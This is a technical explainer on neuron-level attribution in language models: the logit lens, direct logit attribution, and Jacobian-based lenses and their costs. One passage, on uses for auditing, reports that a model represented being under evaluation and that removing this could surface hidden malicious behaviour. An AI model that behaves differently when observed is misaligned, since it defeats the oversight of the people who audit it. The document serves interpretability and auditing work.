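# Static neuron attribution with the logit lens: how it works, what it costs and how far it agrees with causal methods

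## Neurons, predictions and the attribution problem

Static neuron attribution estimates which neurons in a language model produced a given answer, using the model's weights and the numbers it computes in one ordinary run. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that converts a vector from inside the network into scores for words, as if no later layers followed. The main advantage of static attribution is that it takes less computation than alternative methods, which either alter the network and run it again or compute gradients through it. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a version for questions whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months.

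A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary often has more than 30,000 tokens. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model that answers correctly assigns the highest probability to "Paris". The models discussed here are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part (also called an MLP).

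### From the prompt to "Paris"

At each token position a transformer maintains a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer computes something from its current value and adds the result back in. Write $h^{l}$ for the stream after layer $l$, $A^{l}$ for what that layer's attention adds and $F^{l}$ for what its feed-forward part adds. Then

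$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + A^{l} + F^{l}.$$

Attention consists of several heads, and only heads move information from one position to another. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. The model makes its prediction from the last position, at the word "is", where the vector at first encodes little more than that word. Attention heads therefore have to move information about "France" to that position.

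In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced this in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They filled 15 prompt templates with 15 countries and decoded the last position's vector after every layer. The country name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two heads, one in each of those layers, carried the country name to the last position, and a deep feed-forward layer then added a vector that shifted the residual stream towards the capital. However, the layer-9 head could map some countries to their capitals by itself, and the final layer pushed the correct answer back down.

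After the last layer, the model divides the final vector by its overall size $s$ (the root mean square of its entries) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. That matrix has one row $e_w$ for each token $w$. The inner product of the row with the vector is the token's score, or logit:

$$z_w = \frac{e_w \cdot h^{L}}{s}.$$

The normalisation step also rescales each coordinate by a learned factor, which one can fold into $e_w$. (GPT-2 uses an older normalisation that subtracts the mean as well. That step is linear and leaves the argument intact.)

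The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In an example from Yu and Ananiadou, a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets probabilities of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. Adding the same amount to all four logits leaves these probabilities unchanged. So a component that raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 doesn't make "Paris" more likely if it also raises every other logit by 2.

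A logit is also a score for a token rather than a meaning. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Readout Prism* that "bug" has the same row of the unembedding whether the prompt concerns insects or software.

### A feed-forward layer as a sum of neurons

A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. Each neuron $k$ has a fixed output vector $v_k$, and on a given input it has an activation $m_k$, a single number. The layer multiplies each output vector by its activation and adds up the results:

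$$F^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} m_k^{l}\, v_k^{l}.$$

This is an exact rewriting of the layer's matrix multiplication. Some models also add a constant bias vector, which does not belong to any neuron. In GPT-2 the activation comes from one inner product, $m_k = g(u_k \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the normalised stream entering the layer, $u_k$ is the neuron's input vector and $g$ is a nonlinear function that suppresses negative values. Changing "France" to "Italy" changes the activations but not the output vectors.

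One could split $F^{l}$ into other vectors just as exactly. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the standard reason for using these. Without the function $g$, one could rotate the hidden units arbitrarily and get the same network. Because $g$ acts on each hidden unit separately, it breaks this symmetry and makes individual units more likely to mean something on their own.

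Many researchers think a model's concepts are spread over combinations of neurons. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) identified sets of neurons whose removal made a model lose one abstract pattern, such as a tipping point, and found that the vast majority of those neurons contributed to several patterns or topics. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly reproduced the model's subject-verb agreement when all the others were held at their average values. Neurons therefore seem to be a workable unit of analysis, at least for that task.

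Llama-type models compute the activation differently. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced the design, a gated layer with three weight matrices in place of two. Each neuron now has two input vectors, a gate vector and a linear one:

$$m_k = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},k} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},k} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(a) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $a$ for strongly positive ones. The second factor has no lower bound. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that if the gate product is strongly positive and the linear product strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. The same neuron can therefore add the vector on one prompt and subtract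 it on another.

Suppose that $e_{\text{Paris}} \cdot v_k = -0.5$. In GPT-2, where activations barely go below zero, such a neuron can lower the logit of "Paris" but barely raise it. In Llama, an activation of $-4$ makes it contribute $+2$ (before the division by $s$). Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $v$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's output vector is therefore arbitrary unless the activation is known. Yu and Ananiadou study GPT2-large and Llama-7B. They write the activation with a single inner product, which fits only GPT2-large, but the sum over neurons holds for both models.

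### Which terms produced the answer?

Substituting these sums into the logit gives, at the last position,

$$z_{\text{Paris}} = \frac{1}{s}\Big[\, e_{\text{Paris}} \cdot h^{0} + \sum_{l} e_{\text{Paris}} \cdot A^{l} + \sum_{l}\sum_{k} m_k^{l}\,\big(e_{\text{Paris}} \cdot v_k^{l}\big) \Big].$$

The attribution problem is to find which terms of this sum produced the answer. An obvious approach is to rank the neurons by the size of $m_k^{l}(e_{\text{Paris}} \cdot v_k^{l})/s$, which is called direct logit attribution. However, "produced" has two meanings, and ranking neurons this way solves the problem for only one of them.

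The **direct effect** of a neuron is the change in the output when its activation changes and every other component keeps its value from the original run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the unembedding measures this effect if $s$ also stays fixed. Setting the activation to zero then lowers the "Paris" logit by exactly the neuron's term in the sum.

The **total effect** is the change in the output when the neuron's activation changes and all later layers respond. For example, a neuron in a middle layer might write something like "European country" into the stream. Its output vector may have no component along "Paris", which makes its direct effect zero, but its total effect could be large if later neurons need that vector to activate. The direct effect also depends on the neuron's position. A neuron acting above the word "France" has no direct effect on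 what follows "is", because its output can reach the last position only through an attention head.

**Ablation**, the usual way to measure a total effect, replaces the neuron's activation and runs the rest of the model again. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from one other prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is". These choices measure somewhat different effects. Setting the activation to zero removes everything the neuron contributes, but may also put the network in a state that no real text would cause, a risk that Ferrando and colleagues stress. Using an average over prompts about other countries, as Lv and colleagues did for larger components, keeps whatever marks the prompt as a question about capitals and removes only what is specific to France.

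A neuron's **gradient** is the change in the "Paris" logit per unit of change in its activation, for very small changes. It includes the effects that pass through later layers. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every neuron.

The **Jacobian** collects such slopes for the whole stream. It is a matrix $J^{l}$ that describes how a small nudge to the vector after layer $l$ shifts the vector after the last layer. The stream carries the nudge forward unchanged, and later layers add their reactions to it, so at a single position

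$$J^{l} = I + (\text{reactions of the later layers}).$$

With $s$ frozen, the neuron's gradient is $e_{\text{Paris}} \cdot J^{l} v_k / s$. Direct logit attribution keeps only the identity matrix $I$ from $J^{l}$ and drops the rest. How much this omission matters depends on how strongly later layers respond to the neuron's output. It has no effect in the last feed-forward layer, because no layers follow.

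### Hundreds of thousands of candidates

Measuring every neuron's total effect by ablating neurons one at a time takes one rerun per neuron per prompt. GPT2-large has 36 layers of 5,120 feed-forward neurons, or 184,320 in total, and Llama-7B has 32 layers of 11,008, or 352,256. Yu and Ananiadou used 3,141 sentences for Llama-7B, and testing every neuron on all of them would take about 1.1 billion reruns. Treating the same neuron at different token positions as separate candidates, as Arora and colleagues do, multiplies the number of reruns by the length of the prompt. Llama-7B is small by current standards; the model in *How Language Models Make Analogies* has about 1.1 million neurons.

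Even the exhaustive test could miss important neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons, out of 86,016 in the same six layers, that shapes what a model predicts after the word "an". The model's top token had an average probability of 0.57, and removing all six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, so ablating neurons one at a time would have missed the group. Testing every combination is impractical, since Llama-7B has about 62 billion pairs of neurons and far more groups of six. A score that adds up across neurons would be very useful here if it were accurate.

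### The case for static scoring, premise by premise

Neuron attributions could help people edit and audit models. Someone who knows which neurons produce a false or outdated answer might edit those neurons and leave the rest of the model alone. Yu and Ananiadou suggest editing neurons to reduce hallucinations, toxicity and gender bias, and concede that the method would equally help someone increase them. Arora and colleagues are interested in oversight, because a faithful account of a model's internals may reveal reasoning steps that never appear in its output. Auditors already read models' internals, though they read whole stream vectors rather than single neurons. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, such readings showed that a model internally represented being in an evaluation, and removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious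 behaviour. With the wrong list of neurons, an editor would change the wrong part of the model, and an auditor might clear a model on bad evidence.

The argument that static scores are good enough for such uses rests on five premises.

1. *The output is a sum of contributions.* For logits this is simple algebra once $s$ is fixed. For probabilities it is false, because of the softmax, and a score based on probabilities (such as Yu and Ananiadou's, which uses the change in the answer's log-probability) has to cope with that.

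2. *The projection reads each contribution correctly.* Training fits the unembedding to vectors from the last layer. Applying it to a neuron in layer 15 assumes that a direction means the same thing there as at the end.

3. *The direct effect predicts the total effect.* Elhage and colleagues observed that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do delete. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) gives a concrete case of such erasure in a four-layer model, where direct logit attribution misleads.

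4. *The method is cheaper.* Compared with 352,256 reruns it surely is. Gradients are the harder comparison. In the tests by Arora and colleagues, integrated gradients, which average slopes along a path, took ten backward passes to score all the neurons, and a newer gradient method took one. The projections onto the vocabulary are not free either.

5. *A high score marks the place where the model stores the fact.* A neuron that writes "Paris" may only be passing on what earlier components worked out. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to a particular entity, and suppressing one of them makes the model lose its facts about that entity. Such a neuron gives access to the facts and need not write any answer itself, so a score for direct contributions to "Paris" could easily rank it low.

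Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven other static scores and left the comparison with gradient and causal methods to future work.

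## Reading a neuron's output as words

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who applied GPT-2's unembedding to the whole residual stream at intermediate layers and looked at the most probable tokens. Very early layers often gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the prediction was often close to final well before the last of the 48 layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the early prediction was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".

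A model could compute the same function as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors arbitrarily from layer to layer, and the unembedding would then turn the intermediate vectors into gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to a running sum, which tends to keep directions the same between layers, and training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. Even so, the lens may miss information in the stream that scores over tokens cannot express.

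### From the whole stream to single neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the same projection to individual neurons. They viewed each neuron's input vector as a key that detects a pattern in the text, and its output vector as a value that should favour tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons. Graduate students read the 25 pieces of text that most activated each of 160 random neurons, and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron.

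The researchers tested the output vectors more strictly. For each neuron, they checked whether the token with the highest projected score was the actual next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so the projection clearly carries information there, but more than 96% of neurons still didn't match. Some of these may promote a sensible word that doesn't come next in that one text. In one of the best cases, a neuron in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most, such as "owing in large part".

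Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for themes instead of exact next words. Annotators read the top 30 tokens of randomly chosen output vectors and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. One GPT-2 neuron has "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi" near the top. The annotators linked 37% of GPT-2's top tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. Since people evidently find themes in random lists too, a plausible-looking list is weak evidence by itself. Projecting the output of a whole layer worked worse than projecting single neurons. Excluding function words and punctuation, annotators linked 11.8% of the top tokens to a concept for layer outputs, compared with 36.7% for neurons.

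Interventions give better evidence that the lists mean something. In the same study, Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons whose top tokens included words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. They chose the neurons partly by reading them with the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for the average effect of later layers.

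Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to all the weights, including neurons' input vectors and the matrices of attention heads, without running the model on any text. They also searched from words to neurons. They averaged the embeddings of "cm", "kg" and "inches", ranked GPT-2 medium's output vectors by their inner product with the average, and found neurons related to measurement. However, one of their results is a problem for interpreting neurons through their output vectors. When they trained GPT-2 further on film reviews, the changes in neurons' input vectors projected to words like "amazing" and "masterpiece", but the changes in the output vectors did not.

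### The procedure

Reading a neuron requires only its output vector $v$ and the model's last few parameters. First, multiply each coordinate of $v$ by the learned factor that the final normalisation applies to that coordinate. These factors are the gain, $\gamma$. (For GPT-2, subtract the average of the vector's entries beforehand.) Then take the inner product with every row of the unembedding, and sort the tokens by the result. If $r_w$ is the raw row for token $w$, the score is

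$$r_w \cdot (\gamma \odot v) = e_w \cdot v, \qquad e_w = \gamma \odot r_w,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

Many researchers skip the gain, but this can change which token scores highest, because the gain stretches some coordinates more than others. Dar and colleagues justify ignoring normalisation by arguing that it changes only an update's magnitude, not its direction. That is true of the division by $s$ but not of the gain. Suppose $v = (1, 1)$, the raw row for "Paris" is $(2, 0)$ and the raw row for "Lyon" is $(0, 1.5)$. Without the gain, "Paris" scores 2 and "Lyon" scores 1.5. With a gain of $(0.5, 1)$, "Paris" scores 1 and "Lyon" still scores 1.5.

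In practice the lists seem fairly robust. Geva and colleagues (2022) compared the top 30 tokens of GPT-2's output vectors with and without the full normalisation and found an average overlap of 64.5%. Dividing by a positive number can't reorder a list, so the differences must come from the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias. This overlap is enough to recognise a theme, but it is less reassuring for attribution, which depends on a single token's score.

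Yu and Ananiadou give readouts for Llama-7B on the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball". The top ten tokens of neuron 1674 in layer 22 are "Jazz", "jazz", "basketball", "rock", "Basketball", "Rock", "hockey", "Hockey", "Pop" and "rugby". Ignoring capitalization, these are six words, three about sport and three about music, though "Jazz" might also refer to the Utah Jazz basketball team. The neuron's output vector is fixed, so whenever the neuron pushes up "basketball", it also pushes up "rock".

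Such mixtures may matter less than they appear to. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. To separate mixtures, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weight vector into several "channels", each with its own list of tokens. For the gate vector of one neuron in Gemma 2 2B, the lists included words about time, negations and terms from interface programming.

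### Readout, logit contribution and probability effect

The list of scores $e_w \cdot v$ is the neuron's **readout**. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt, including prompts on which the neuron is inactive.

The neuron's **direct logit contribution** to a token is its term in the sum for that token's logit, $c_w = m\,(e_w \cdot v)/s$. Computing this term is called direct logit attribution, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents as an extension of the logit lens to individual components, down to single neurons. Some definitions omit $s$, including the one García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use for attention heads in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Omitting $s$ doesn't affect a ranking within one prompt, but it makes contributions hard to compare across prompts.

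The neuron's **probability effect** is the change in a token's probability when one adds the neuron's contribution. It depends on what the neuron does to all the other tokens. With $s$ fixed, if $p_w$ is the probability without the neuron and $p'_w$ the probability with it, then

$$\frac{p'_w}{p_w} = \frac{e^{c_w}}{\sum_t p_t\, e^{c_t}}.$$

The probability of $w$ rises only if $e^{c_w}$ exceeds its average over the vocabulary, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Geva and colleagues (2022) concluded that any positive contribution raises a token's probability, but they treated the softmax's denominator as a constant. A positive contribution only guarantees that the token becomes more likely relative to tokens that receive a smaller contribution.

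Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with their vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the neuron acts. Take a neuron with readout scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and ignore the division by $s$:

| Activation | Contributions to the four logits | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3%, 9%, 24%, 64% |
| 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 20%, 7%, 20%, 53% |
| 2 | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 64%, 3%, 9%, 24% |
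| −2 | −6, −2, −2, −2 | 0%, 9%, 24%, 66% |

The readout is the same in every row. With an activation of 2, the neuron adds 2 to the last token's logit, but that token's probability falls from 64% to 24% because the neuron also adds 6 to a competing token's logit. With an activation of −2, the neuron subtracts 2 from the last token's logit, but that token's probability rises slightly.

The basketball neuron's readout also differs from the model's answer. Its top token is "Jazz", so with a positive activation it raises the logit of "Jazz" more than that of "basketball". The model still answers "basketball" because other components raise that token's logit relative to that of "Jazz". One of them is an attention neuron in layer 15 whose top tokens are mostly about basketball.

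Studying the difference between two logits is one way to account for competition between tokens while still working in logits. The difference cancels anything a component adds equally to both. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this difference for pairs of candidate labels. It also includes a useful check, which adds up the contributions of all components and compares the total with the difference the model actually computed. The mean error was 0.045 nats (units of natural log-odds) in a Qwen model and 0.048 in SmolLM3.

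### Why the scale has to be frozen

The division by $s$ is the only step between the final vector and the logits that isn't linear. Write $s(h)$ for the root mean square of a vector $h$ (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), and let $x_j$ be what component $j$ adds to the final vector $h$. The sum of contributions

$$z_w = \sum_j \frac{e_w \cdot x_j}{s(h)}$$

is exact as long as every term uses the scale of the whole vector, computed once in the original run. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the trick as treating the standard deviation as a constant, which leaves the model's result unchanged. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) objects that the contribution of a single component is not additively separable, because normalisation is non-linear. Both are right.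 The terms add up to the logit in the run that took place, but $s$ depends on every component, so a term need not equal the change that would follow from removing its component.

For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, one neuron adds $(3, 0)$, another adds $(0, 4)$, and $e_w = (1, 1)$. The scale of $(3, 4)$ is 3.54, so the neurons contribute 0.85 and 1.13, and the logit is 1.98. Normalising each neuron's vector separately would make both contributions 1.41, and they would add up to 2.83 instead of 1.98.

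Normalising separately also makes the two neurons look equally important. This happens in general, because

$$\frac{m v}{s(m v)} = \operatorname{sign}(m)\,\frac{v}{s(v)}.$$

The size of the activation cancels, so a neuron gets the same score whether its activation is 0.1 or 10. This is harmless for a readout, where only the order of the tokens matters, but it makes the score useless as a measure of the neuron's contribution.

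Removing the second neuron in the example lowers the logit from 1.98 to 1.41. This drop of 0.57 is only half the neuron's frozen-scale contribution, because the normalisation scales up the shorter vector that remains. A real neuron usually makes up a far smaller part of the stream, and removing it can change $s$ by at most the root mean square of what it added. But even a 1% change in $s$ moves an answer logit of 20 by about 0.2, which could be as much as the neuron contributes directly. Rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it mostly affects the model's confidence, not which token ranks first.

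It might seem better to let $s$ vary and use the slope of the exact formula. Component $x_j$ then gets

$$\frac{e_w \cdot x_j}{s(h)} - z_w\,\frac{h \cdot x_j}{\lVert h \rVert^2}.$$

Summed over all components, the first part gives $z_w$ and the second gives $-z_w$, so the total is zero. In the example, the neurons get +0.14 and −0.14. Doubling the whole stream leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so contributions that account for the scale have to cancel. Contributions add up to the logit only if the scale is frozen.

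*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) explains that the older normalisation in GPT-2 also has a learned bias, which adds to each logit a constant that does not come from any component. When comparing two kinds of input, the paper separates the change in the model's log-odds into a factor from the components and a factor from the scale. This is sensible because a scale frozen on one prompt is not valid on another.

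### Neurons that act through negative activations

Sorting tokens by $e_w \cdot v$ puts the ones that the neuron promotes at the top only if its activation is positive. Geva and colleagues could assume this in 2020 because their model's activations were never negative. In Llama-type models, a gated neuron's activation is often negative, which means the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it.

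Shone and Dunlap give a clear example in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 (L28 n2760). This neuron adds "John" to the residual stream both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it adds a vector along $-v$. Sorting the readout of $v$ in the usual way therefore puts "John" near the bottom and the tokens that the neuron pushes down at the top. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't help, because it never mentions "John".

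You can't tell from the output vector alone which end of the list matters, and for some neurons both may. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a Qwen3.6 model have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Some researchers therefore count the two signs of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", a term explained in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). Even in GPT-2, where activations can't fall below about −0.17, Geva and colleagues (2022) sometimes found neurons with negative activations among the ten largest contributors to a layer.

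For a gated neuron, it is therefore safer to read both ends of the list and choose between them by the sign of the neuron's activation on the prompt. The direct logit contribution accounts for the sign automatically because it multiplies the readout score by the signed activation. A score that used the activation's absolute value would wrongly count L28 n2760 as lowering the logit for "John".

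## How well the reading works in middle layers

A neuron's direct logit contribution is exact in every layer once $s$ is fixed, but its meaning is less clear in middle layers. If layer 15 uses one direction for "Paris" and later layers convert it into the direction that the unembedding maps to "Paris", a neuron that writes the layer-15 direction will have a readout of unrelated tokens, although it may matter a great deal to the answer. Yu and Ananiadou's score is also affected by errors in the logit-lens probabilities of the stream at the neuron's own layer, because it is calculated from those probabilities.

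### What goes wrong when one decodes early

The final vector is the stream after layer $l$ plus everything that later layers add:

$$h^{L} = h^{l} + \sum_{j>l}\big(A^{j} + F^{j}\big).$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. This works reasonably well for GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it fails on several other models. On one passage of text, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the last token the model had read.

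Even where the lens gives plausible words, it is biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit-lens probabilities over many positions and compared the result with the same average for the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. Roughly, the lens gives the tokens the model predicts 16 to 32 times too little probability, as a geometric average. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' difference in size. The bias matters for scoring neurons because the softmax weights a neuron's effect on each competing token by that token's current probability. If the lens gives most of the probability to the wrong competitors, the neuron's estimated effect on probability will also be wrong.

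This is partly because the later layers' additions do not average to zero. The model can come to rely on that average as a constant, which the logit lens leaves out. The residual stream's statistics also change with depth. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two coordinates with such high variance that they dominate the rest. Even with those two removed, the covariance matrix (which records how much each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together) drifts smoothly from layer to layer. In many models, it changes sharply at the final layer.

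The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $T^{l}$ and a learned constant $b^{l}$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}^{l}(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(T^{l} h + b^{l}).$$

Training adjusts $T^{l}$ and $b^{l}$ to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible, while the model stays frozen. The tuned lens's predictions were consistently better than the logit lens's and much less biased. Belrose and colleagues also found the directions in the stream that most influenced the tuned lens and removed them from the model's stream. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output as well, so the lens relies at least partly on patterns that the model also uses.

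For a single neuron, the tuned readout would be $e_w \cdot T^{l} v$. The tuned lens's constant term drops out because it belongs to no neuron, so a large part of what the tuned lens fixes for the whole stream may not be a problem for neurons. The matrix is also slightly unsuited to scoring neurons, because it learns what the stream predicts, while a neuron's score should reflect what the neuron causes. If a "French text" direction usually appears together with a "Paris" direction, the fit can give the "French text" direction some credit for "Paris" even if no later layer converts one into the other.

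### Replacing predictions with nudges

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, addresses this by measuring effects. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built it as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer $l$ and a token position $t$.
2. Compute how a tiny nudge to the stream there would shift the final-layer vector at that position and at every later one. Each of these is a Jacobian matrix.
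3. Average the matrices over all such pairs of positions, and over 1,000 texts resembling the model's training data.
4. To read a vector, multiply it by the averaged matrix, then apply the normalisation and the unembedding as usual.

In symbols,

$$\bar J^{l} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{l}_{t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{score}_w(v) = e_w \cdot \bar J^{l} v .$$

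Replacing $\bar J^{l}$ with the identity matrix gives back the logit lens, as *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) notes.

The J-lens averages Jacobians across prompts to isolate a vector's general tendency to make the model say a word, since a Jacobian from one prompt mixes that tendency with how that prompt uses the vector. The average also covers words the model might say later, not only the next one. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five on a prompt that also asked it to "introspect deeply", the J-lens gave words like "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". The predicted next token replaced these only in the last few layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts were noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

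There is a neat mathematical link between this and fitting a linear map to predict the final vector. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives it with a version of Stein's lemma. Let $f(h)$ be the final vector as a function of the stream at layer $l$. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

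and the right-hand side is exactly the matrix that a least-squares regression would find. So in this ideal case it doesn't matter whether one averages nudges or fits predictions. In other cases it can matter a lot. Suppose the stream is a single number and the later layers cube it. If that number is always $1$ or $-1$, the average slope is 3, but the best line through the two points has slope 1.

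The J-lens does not always beat the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. Under the J-lens, the correct answer ranked 11,184 at the first of these layers and had improved only to 405 by the ninth. The J-lens also lost on a task where the post says the theory predicts an advantage. The post used 30 texts to fit the lens, but refitting on 150 changed little. One possible reason is that the residual stream carries a vector directly to the output only at its own position, so averaging over later positions gives less weight to the path that matters most for the next token. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens works best. However, the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that accompany the J-lens paper include an independent replication of some of its findings on an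 open-weight model, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

Two later versions try to clean up the early layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* starts from the suspicion that errors build up as slopes pass backwards through many layers. The R-lens changes the rules for computing those slopes and leaves the model's forward computation alone:

- It treats the normalisation's scale as a constant, the same trick that makes direct logit attribution add up.
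- It does something similar for Swish, which multiplies its input $a$ by a factor between 0 and 1. The R-lens holds that factor fixed, so the slope is simply the factor.
- It halves the slopes through each side of a gated neuron's product. If the gate side is 3 and the linear side is 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each side by its ordinary slope gives 6 twice, or 12 in total. Halving brings the total back to 6.

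On the token "sushi" in "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens reads out "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens does so only at layer 14. The modified slopes no longer measure the true effect of a nudge, so examples like this need a causal check. The post runs one on 30 two-step questions by removing the direction for the intermediate concept (such as "Japan") from the stream. On nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions. However, R-lens readouts were no better than J-lens readouts on the smallest models of either type tested.

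In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a further refinement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* as preliminary work. The J-lens weights all positions equally, though some contribute very noisy slopes. The J++ lens groups similar stream vectors into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. It also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor.

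### What a lens costs

Each of these corrections reduces to one matrix per layer, which makes it compatible with static attribution. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so one can compute and store $\bar J^{l} v$ for all neurons in advance. Scoring a new prompt then needs no gradient and takes about as much computation as with the logit lens. *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* found that reading the stream while a model generates text adds almost no overhead, provided one tracks a small set of words.

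Fitting is the expensive part:

| Lens | What fitting requires |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | 250 training steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total |
| J-lens | Backward passes through the model on about 1,000 texts |
| R-lens | The same as the J-lens, with negligible extra cost |
| J++ lens | A Jacobian per cluster, plus training the weights that combine them |

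The J-lens takes far more computation than one backward pass per text. Each backward pass gives a single row of the Jacobian (for all layers at once), so an exact calculation takes as many passes per text as the residual stream has coordinates. For Llama-7B that is 4,096 passes per text, or about 4.1 million for 1,000 texts. People often use far fewer texts. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* used 25 for its matched lenses, which would take about 100,000 passes at 4,096 per text. The tuned lens needs many more tokens but no backward pass through the model's layers, since its gradients stop at the learned matrix.

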